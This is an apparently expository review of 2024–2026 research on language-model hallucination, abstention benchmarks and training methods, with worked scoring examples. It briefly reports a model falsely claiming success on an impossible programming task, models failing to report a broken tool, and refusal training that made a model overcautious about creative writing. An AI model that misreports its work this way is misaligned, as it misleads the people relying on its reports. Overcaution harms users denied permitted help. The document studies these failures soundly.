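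Some graders apply different rules to real and invented subjects. The grader in *Composition Collapse* (2026) accepts "insufficient evidence" as an answer about an invented subject but marks it wrong for a real fact from before the model's training cutoff. It also marks an answer wrong if a required part is missing, such as the month when the question asks for month and year. A model that knows only the year therefore loses nothing by guessing the month and may be marked correct.

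*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests systems when access restrictions block some of the relevant documents. It argues for scoring partial answers separately, because an incomplete summary can be useful if it states what is missing but can mislead if it looks complete.

### False claims inside abstentions

Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that counted as abstentions in their test with invented names. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 23 (17.2% of the 64) included something false or non-existent. With so few responses, the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%.

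PhantomBench's hallucination rates exclude these false claims. The six main models failed to abstain in 25% of responses on average. If 17.2% of their abstentions also contained false claims, about 38% of their responses would contain a fabrication.

Some abstentions in PhantomBench still presuppose that the invented thing is real. For example, a model might say that an invented battle has no agreed date. This has the same form as a good partial answer about a real battle, and a grader that checks only for abstention would give both full credit.

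*It's All Training* (2026) tested Baguettotron-MoE, a model trained entirely on synthetic text, on 600 real entities that weren't among the subjects used to generate that text. The model abstained on 401 of them, but those responses still contained 4,716 claims, about 12 each. The available evidence supported 1,988 claims, contradicted 299 and was inconclusive for the other 2,429. About 13% of the claims that could be settled were false, and the share among the rest is unknown.

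The model abstained on 59% of entities whose names appeared somewhere in its training text, compared with 67% of all 600. This may be because a few mentions make a model more willing to answer. But OLMoE, a model trained on web text, also abstained less on these entities, so these entities may simply be better known.

### Identifying the subject and getting the details right

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate knowing what a subject is from knowing facts about it. Their benchmark uses real entities from Wikidata. They ask a model to describe each one in about 200 words and include three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

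Software first checks whether the model abstained, then compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description. If the two are similar enough in meaning and wording, the response counts as aligned, meaning the model has roughly the right subject. The software checks the three details only in aligned responses. Its results matched human judgments 79% of the time on the subject and 88% on the details.

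The figures below are percentages of all responses. Those for the three OpenAI models are calculated from the published rates, which divide hallucinations by the responses that weren't abstentions.

| Model | Aligned with the subject | Hallucinated the subject | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.80 | 30.00 | 31.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.80 | 58.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78 | 22 | 0.40 |
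| GPT-5 mini | 46 | 4 | 49.67 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 7 | 10.07 |

Llama and Gemma identified the same share of subjects, but Gemma hallucinated nearly twice as often because it hardly ever abstained. Robertson and colleagues think GPT-5 mini abstained too often, since it declined to answer almost half the questions. They may be right, but they don't show how many of those questions it could have answered correctly. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA test, when GPT-5 mini guessed on questions it otherwise declined, most of its guesses were wrong.

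GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini behave very differently but have nearly the same overall score (49.6% and 48.1%). Each correct detail earns one point out of three, and so does a complete abstention. Abstentions contributed about 17 of GPT-5 mini's 50 percentage points.

The same scoring discourages partial abstention, because a detail that the model leaves out counts as wrong. Suppose Tavorim had a Wikipedia page and the question asked for her field, employer and birth year. If the response passes the subject check, the scores would be:

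| What the model does | Points out of 3 | Details counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the whole question | 1 | 0 |
| Gives her field and invents the rest | 1 | 2 |
| Gives her field and admits it doesn't know the rest | 1 | 2 |
| Describes her work but admits it knows none of the three details | 0 | 3 |

A model that invents two details gets the same score as one that marks them as unknown, and it would get a higher score if either guess were correct. A model that can identify her but can't supply any of the three details would score higher by answering that it has no information about her at all.

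This also makes the comparison of small and large models harder to interpret. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted responses had the wrong subject, compared with 12% for the largest proprietary models. The error rate for details fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Robertson and colleagues conclude that large models usually recognise the subject but lack specific knowledge about it. That fits the description of partial knowledge, but the error rate for details doesn't separate those the models made up from those they left out.

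### Six types of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of reasons to abstain. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, sorted into six types.

| Type | Why the model should abstain | How leading models did |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Generally well |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Often gave a definite answer |
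| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Better accuracy went with worse abstention on one dataset |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person's viewpoint | Results varied widely |
| Underspecified context | The problem or passage lacks a needed detail | Results varied widely and were often poor |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | Worse than on unknown answers |

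Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did no better on average than the smallest. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

A question about where Tavorim works doesn't fit any of the six types. Its premise is true, its meaning is clear, and it has a documented answer that a model could have learned. *AbstentionBench* therefore tells us little about partial knowledge in a model's weights, although its questions with missing context resemble the incomplete documents discussed in the previous section.

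### The effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* also compares two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built on. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average, even in maths and science. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

Two other papers agree. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but don't act on them. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning makes models refuse less often when it doesn't discourage overconfident answers. Adding artificial unanswerable maths problems to the training reduced this effect.

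Later results are less consistent. Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, but they compare different models, so reasoning may not be the cause. When they let GPT-OSS 20B reason for longer, it supplied dates for 31% of invented terms, down from 55%. The effect of reasoning also depended on the model in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

Results also differ for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that software can check. In *AbstentionBench*, this stage made the open model Tülu worse at abstaining. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) asked another open model, OLMo 3, for biographies of 500 real people after each stage of its training. The model refused 9 of these requests after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It refused 200 after preference training and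 229 after reinforcement learning.

These two results could both be right, because a model that refuses more questions about real people doesn't necessarily handle unanswerable questions better. Together, the studies suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on what else the training rewards, as well as on how much the model reasons.

### Refusal examples and unfamiliar facts

Developers can teach abstention by asking a model questions, finding the ones it gets wrong, and training it to reply "I don't know" to those. But if the answers in the other training examples contain facts the model never learned, imitating them means stating things it doesn't know.

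Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models hallucinate more as the share of new facts in fine-tuning grows, according to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). To find out why, Dang and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They first taught a small Qwen model facts about 2,000 of these people. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions, using familiar facts for three of the four attributes and entirely new facts for the fourth.

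The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. Its accuracy on questions about real entities also fell. The harm was greatest when every example of an attribute was new, even if there were few examples.

Dang and colleagues then measured how much the model used the person's name when it began its answer. With more new facts in its training, the model used the name less and made more mistakes. A model that stops using the name "Tavorim" has only the words "coastal scientist" to go on, so it could easily answer "Delft". When they restricted how much training could change the model's attention, accuracy on that attribute improved, which supports the idea that using the name less helps cause the mistakes. Adding some familiar facts at the end of training also restored most of the lost accuracy. The test shows that unfamiliar facts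 can cause errors, but it didn't measure abstention, so it doesn't show that they make a model less willing to decline.

Becker and colleagues broke 3,468 example answers into separate claims and tested whether the untrained base model could recall each one when asked in several ways. They removed the claims it couldn't recall and rewrote the answers, replacing an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

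| Qwen 3 4B, biographies of 500 real people | Ordinary examples | Only claims the model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies refused | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims in the other biographies | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims that were supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Training on familiar claims made the biographies more accurate but halved the amount of correct information they contained. It also made the model somewhat overcautious: it refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

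In a separate experiment, they kept the number of refusal examples at 302 and changed only the claims in the other answers. The model refused to write 214 biographies when its existing knowledge covered all the factual claims in those answers, 13 when it covered half, and 4 when it covered none. Refusal examples therefore had little effect on biographies unless the other answers stayed within the model's knowledge.

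This training doesn't clearly teach partial abstention. The rewriting deletes an unknown claim without mentioning the gap, so a model could learn to leave out Tavorim's employer without learning to tell the user that it doesn't know who the employer is. Becker and colleagues also note that their method treats each claim as either known or unknown, though a model may know it only partly.

### Rewards for abstaining

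Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model gives three wrong answers and one abstention, the average score is −0.75, and training encourages the abstention because it scores above average. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, so training discourages the abstention. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong. When *TruthRL* used only two reward levels, scoring abstentions the same as wrong answers, abstention fell almost to zero.

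However, this reward seems to improve the answers more than the choice of when to abstain. In their comparison of abstention methods, Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL against a simpler approach that leaves the model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers, with both answering the same number of questions. Across three models and three datasets, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. The simpler approach did about as well, at 84.6%, with the best confidence measure they tested. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because its training had also corrected some of the model's answers.

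Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and then withheld low-confidence answers. At the same answer rate, their error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A developer can also adjust the confidence threshold after training, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards hardly changed how often it answered.

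Neither approach gives credit for the known part of an incomplete answer. Under TruthRL's three reward levels, the answer "she works on estuaries, but I don't know where" would presumably score 0, the same as "I don't know". A confidence threshold on the whole answer would keep or discard both parts together.

### From invented subjects to real ones

Training on invented names would be convenient, because developers can make as many as they like and the right response is always to decline, but it might teach a model only to decline unfamiliar names. That wouldn't help with a scientist the model only partly knows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned from examples carries over poorly to other domains and models. Even Cheang and colleagues' refusal training, which used real subjects, worked much less well on errors that drew on real associations.

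A direct test would train a model to decline questions about invented scientists, then ask it about real ones, with separate questions for details it can recall and details it can't. The closest evidence comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), which trained a model on documents that presented invented things as real. The gap between the average probability the model gave to real entities being real and the average for invented ones fell from 0.938 to 0.620, but the model stayed about 95% confident that real entities were real. Training on invented subjects can change how a model treats invented names without changing its belief in real ones. However, the test measured whether the model believed that things existed, not whether it declined to give details about them.

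Becker and colleagues tested transfer in the opposite direction. After training Qwen on claims it knew, they gave it equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from an existing benchmark. The table's rates for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary → known claims only | Answerable questions refused: ordinary → known claims only |
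|---|---|---|
| It concerns an invented concept | 43.9% → 66.3% | 12% → 27% |
| An invented concept replaces a noun in a real question | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24% → 47% |
| It has a false premise | 56.6% → 64.1% | 12% → 23% |

The training made the model decline many more questions about invented concepts, so learning to stay within its knowledge carried over to them. But the model also refused about twice as many answerable questions. The gap between its refusal rates for invented concepts and answerable questions widened from 32 to 40 percentage points, which means it got somewhat better at telling the two apart. The gap between false-premise and answerable questions narrowed from 45 to 42 points, so there the model had only become more reluctant to answer.

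## Whether tests with fictional entities understate fabrication in use

Suppose a developer reports that its model made up answers to only 5% of questions about invented people, papers and companies. A reader might expect it to make things up even less often in ordinary use, where most questions concern real things that the model could have learned about. One argument says this is too optimistic:

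1. People mostly ask about real things, not invented ones.
2. Models fabricate more often about real things they partly know than about invented ones.
3. So a low fabrication rate on invented names understates how often a model fabricates in use.

The evidence for the first two statements is fair, but the third doesn't follow from them, because many questions may concern subjects well covered in the model's training data.

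### What people ask about

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, built a test from WildChat, a collection of one million real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out proper nouns from users' English messages, then used GPT-4o to check them and drop names with several meanings. They searched Google for each remaining name and kept the usable pages among the top ten results.

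This left 7,919 entities, from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of them, the pages didn't include a Wikipedia article. Tests built on Wikipedia, such as the main factual questions in HalluLens, therefore leave out many things people bring up with chatbots.

We can't use the collection to estimate how often people ask about things that don't exist, because Zhao and colleagues removed every name that had no usable web page. They would probably have removed both a reference that another chatbot had made up and a real family business with no website. Facts about that business are absent facts for a model, so an estimate of how much ordinary use resembles a test with invented names should count real subjects like this too.

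The 52% is also a share of entities, not of questions. Zhao and colleagues asked each model one question about each entity, however many users had mentioned it, and users presumably mention Nigeria far more often than the driving school. Users also mention names without wanting facts about them, as when they ask for a short story set in Nigeria.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

The second statement rests mainly on Fan and colleagues' small comparison of niche and invented items, and Şenol and colleagues' larger dataset also supports it. The best objection is that it isn't true of every model. Averaged over Jung and Gonen's four types of question, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on about 32% of questions about invented entities and 14% of those about invented terms. Such a model could easily make fewer errors about obscure real subjects, where some of its answers will be right.

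Zhao and colleagues' results bear on a related question, which is whether models do worse on obscure subjects than on well-known ones. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each entity. Software split each answer into separate claims, usually between 20 and 45 of them, and checked each claim against the web pages. Zhao and colleagues then calculated two scores:

- **The ordinary score** is the share of claims that the pages support, leaving out answers in which the model declined.
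- **The strict score** gives an answer 1 if the pages support every claim, and 0 if any claim lacks support or the model declines.

All eight models compared had clearly lower strict scores on entities without a Wikipedia page than on entities with one. Models without web search also did worse on rarer names, with rarity measured by how low a probability a small Llama model assigned to the name.

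Zhao and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate more on entities without Wikipedia pages. Declining more of those questions would also lower a model's strict score, but this can't be the main reason for the largest drops, those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because the two models declined only 3.1% and 4.5% of all questions. Even if every refusal by GPT-4o concerned an entity without a Wikipedia page, it would have declined only about 9% of the questions about such entities.

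The test has no invented names, so it can't show whether obscure subjects produce more fabrication than invented ones. Results for GPT-4o from two benchmarks allow a rough comparison, but the outcome depends on whether claims or answers are counted. On HalluLens, GPT-4o accepted 19% of the names generated by language models and 66% of the mixed ones. In Zhao and colleagues' test, about 8% of its claims about real entities lacked support, which is less than either figure. But on the 5,891 entities that none of five leading models declined to answer about, about 60% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. By that measure, GPT-4o did much worse on real entities than on generated names and slightly better than on mixed ones.

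### The weighted average

A model's fabrication rate in use is an average of its rates on different kinds of question, weighted by how often people ask each kind:

rate in use = (share fictional × rate on fictional) + (share niche × rate on niche) + (share well known × rate on well known)

Suppose 1% of questions are about fictional subjects, 19% about niche ones and 80% about well-known ones. These shares and the rates below are made up. Each rate is a percentage of all questions of that kind.

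| Made-up model | Fictional | Niche | Well known | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | 2 | 7.35 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 1 | 3.00 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3.55 |

For model A, the sum is 0.01 × 5 + 0.19 × 30 + 0.80 × 2 = 7.35%. The test with fictional names understates the model's rate in use, as the argument predicts. Model B often fabricates about invented names but rarely about real ones, so the same test overstates its rate in use by a factor of ten.

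Model C is a counterexample to the argument that tests with fictional entities understate fabrication in use. Its users mostly ask about real things, and it fabricates twice as often about niche subjects as about fictional ones. But four fifths of the questions are easy, so its fabrication rate in use is below its 5% rate on fictional names.

The fictional rate understates the rate in use only if it is lower than the average rate on *all* real subjects:

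fictional rate < (share niche × niche rate + share well known × well-known rate) / (share niche + share well known)

If model C's other figures stayed the same, its fabrication rate on niche questions would have to exceed about 17.6%, which is 3.5 times its rate on fictional ones. The share of use that each type of question makes up matters just as much. With model A's rates, and fictional questions still at 1% of use, niche questions would have to make up more than about 10.6%.

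In all three examples, niche questions produce more than half of the fabrications in use (78% for model A, 63% for B and 54% for C). A developer who wanted to reduce fabrication would therefore need to know the niche rate even if the fictional test overstated the total.

Some evidence supports a low rate on well-known subjects. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models, without web search, got down to a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. That is a share of claims, so the share of answers with at least one error would be higher.

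### What developers measure

Developers have the conversations that could show how often each kind of question comes up in real use, but most of their published measurements compare a new model with an older one.

The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI removed identifying details, had the new model answer, and recorded whether the answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially with little reasoning. It expects the error rates in this test to be much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations likely to produce errors.

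Choosing questions this way can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models are equally reliable but make different mistakes. If a tester collects the questions that one of them got wrong, the other will do better on those questions. If many of the flagged errors came from Sol, this effect would favour Astra in the comparison.

Flagged conversations also leave out errors that nobody noticed. A user who asks where Inês Tavorim works and reads "Delft" may have no reason to doubt it, so the collection probably contains too few errors about obscure people. The card's hallucination section has no test with invented subjects. The closest test elsewhere in the card requires the model to use a search tool that isn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

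OpenAI tested a model earlier than GPT-5.2 on prompts meant to resemble everyday conversations. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, a second-hand account, reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking got about 0.8% of claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of responses. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, the same model with web search hallucinated in 36% of its claims about law, 49% about medicine and 53% about research.

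Part of this gap arises because Fan and colleagues also count true claims with the wrong source as errors. But their questions are much harder than most questions people ask, so the gap is some evidence that easy questions keep the overall rate low, as they do for model C.

Results for GPT-5.5 also differ between tests. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports from OpenAI's figures that the model's individual claims were right about 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. On AA-Omniscience's difficult questions about real facts, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder.

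The same model also did badly on a test where the honest response was to admit failure. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model claimed success in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 can therefore seem more or less honest than its predecessor, depending on the test.

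OpenAI also publishes improvements as percentage reductions without stating the starting rate. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the company claims this faster model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. A cut of 52.5% could take the rate from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%, so these figures can't go into a weighted average.

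Developers also test how models handle false premises, and one Anthropic system card covers these separately from factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On MASK, which tests whether pressure can make a model assert something it believes is false, Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time.

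However, a false premise can be about a real subject. For example, a question that asks when Tavorim won a Nobel Prize falsely assumes that a real scientist won one. Mythos Preview's 80.0% is therefore not a score on fictional names, and it can't be compared directly with a score on obscure facts.

The figures above for Google's models come from different generations: Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on invented names and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on difficult real questions. None of these results gives one model's fabrication rates on fictional, niche and well-known subjects under the same conditions.

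### The case for invented names

Answers about invented names are easy to grade because the grader only has to decide whether the model declined to answer. Jung and Gonen checked their automatic grader on 120 responses that four people had also labelled. The grader agreed with the people at least as often as any one of them agreed with the others.

Grading answers about real subjects is much harder. Zhao and colleagues reviewed claims that their software had marked as unsupported and found that 19% to 27% of them, depending on the model, weren't mistakes. Sometimes the software hadn't found the right passage, and sometimes it had misjudged the one it found. Two students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, because they had to understand the papers first.

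The problem is worse for obscure subjects, because the evidence can be missing altogether. Jung and Gonen point out that reliable answers about rare, specialised concepts are often unavailable in any quantity. A researcher who keeps only the well-documented obscure subjects ends up with those that are easier to look up and were perhaps easier for models to learn.

Invented names are also easy to replace. Jung and Gonen's method can turn any list of real terms into invented ones, so a hospital could make its own test from the drugs and diseases its staff ask about. The test would directly measure how a model handles absent facts. Since scores on invented and rare concepts tend to rise and fall together, it could also help the hospital choose between models, though it wouldn't measure the error rate on rare diseases.

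### Web search, long conversations and old test names

Many people now use chatbots that can search the web, and search may affect fabrication about invented and real subjects differently. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because it finds no matches. A search for a rare real name, however, usually returns something. If search nearly eliminates fabrication about invented names but leaves errors about obscure real subjects, a test with fictional entities would understate fabrication more for a chatbot with search than for one without.

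Zhao and colleagues' results partly support this. Models with search coped better with rare names, but two of them, Command R and Command R+, still did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page. Turning search on improved three of the four models tested, while Sonar-Large did better without it. Zhao and colleagues also looked at 119 claims by the two Command models that the software had marked as unsupported:

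| Cause | Share of the 119 claims |
|---|---|
| The search found the right text, but the model departed from it | 43.7% |
| The software marked the claim wrongly | 27.7% |
| Web pages contradicted each other | 17.7% |
| The search returned irrelevant text | 4.2% |
| Other | 6.7% |

Irrelevant search results caused few of these errors. More often, the model had the right page and still got a detail wrong, which can't happen when a search for an invented name returns no pages.

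These models date from 2024, and search can help a lot with simple facts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so it got at most 4.9% wrong. GPT-5 got 44% wrong in Kalai and colleagues' test without a penalty in the prompt. The two tests may have used different settings, but search clearly removes many errors when the answer is on a page the model can read. It seems to help less with finer details, given the high rate of unsupported citations in answers to Fan and colleagues' research questions.

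Conversation length could matter too. Most tests with invented names consist of one question, while a user may ask several. If a model's first answer wrongly places Tavorim at Delft, later answers may name her Dutch research group and its director, whereas a reply that there is no record of Edda Korvalin leaves no false claim to build on. Fan and colleagues found that errors generally rose in later turns, but they compared niche and invented items on only one answer, so we can only guess whether longer conversations widen the gap.

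Published test names can also enter the training data of later models. A model trained on Jung and Gonen's paper might learn that "Methods in Intelligent Human" is an invented conference and decline questions about it, without getting better at declining questions about newly invented names. Its score would then overstate how well it handles invented names in general. But if the model saw the name in a list without that explanation, the name might become familiar enough that the model answers, and the score would understate that ability.

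A tester can prevent publication from affecting the results by inventing new names for each model and keeping them private. Comparing the model's scores on old and new names made by the same method would show whether publication had affected the scores on the old ones.

### A matched test for one model

To tell whether a fictional test understates how often a model fabricates in use, a researcher needs its fabrication rates on comparable fictional, niche and well-known subjects, and the share of users' questions about each kind.

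The researcher could start with 1,000 niche subjects, such as scientists, small companies, medicines and research papers, and match each with a fictional subject and a well-known one of the same type. For Tavorim, these would be Korvalin and a famous coastal scientist. The invented names should be as specific and plausible as the niche ones. To check this, people could rate a mixed list without knowing which names are real.

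The researcher would have to ask the same questions about all three subjects in each group. If the model is asked "Where does the coastal scientist Inês Tavorim work?", it should be asked the same about Korvalin and the famous scientist. The researcher would check the answers about real people against first-hand sources, such as a department's staff page. The niche subjects should also cover several levels of rarity, since the model may answer differently about a scientist with 40 citations than about one with two.

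The researcher would record right, wrong and declined answers separately, because a model's accuracy can depend on which questions it declines. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest overall share of supported claims among the 15 models, at 93.4%, but it declined 27% of the questions. On the entities that none of the five leading models declined, GPT-4o did better, by 95.1% to 93.7%. The researcher would also note partial answers, so that "she studies estuaries, but I don't know where she works" doesn't count as wrong or as a complete refusal.

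To set the weights, the researcher needs a random sample of real conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card describes a method that would work. Before releasing the model, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. It then labelled the responses automatically to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content.

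The same kind of sample could show how often people ask factual questions about each type of subject. Researchers would have to count every question, not every distinct name, and keep subjects for which a search finds nothing. When the model has no search tool, real subjects that appeared after its training would be grouped with the fictional ones.

Model A's results might look like this. The counts are made up and are per 100 questions.

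| Subject | Share of use | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 1% | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Niche | 19% | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Well known | 80% | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 82.65 | 7.35 | 10.00 |

The model gives wrong answers 2.35 percentage points more often in use than on fictional names. With 1,000 questions of each kind, chance could move that difference by about 1.6 points either way, so the researcher could be fairly confident that the fictional test understates the rate in use. With 50 of each, as in Fan and colleagues' sets, chance could move it by about 7 points, and the result would be inconclusive.

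An error in the weights could reverse the result. If niche questions made up only 8% of use and well-known ones 91%, model A's rate in use would be 4.27%, slightly below its fictional rate. The researcher should report the three rates along with the total so that others can apply their own weights. A law firm whose staff mostly ask about little-known cases would get a very different total from a school.

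The test should also use the model as people use it, with search on if the chatbot normally has it, and with some questions placed late in a conversation. Resampling real conversations helps with the late questions because it supplies the earlier turns. But an older model wrote the replies in those turns, so any mistakes in them are its own. To see how the new model builds on its own mistakes, the researcher would have to have it write every reply from the first turn.
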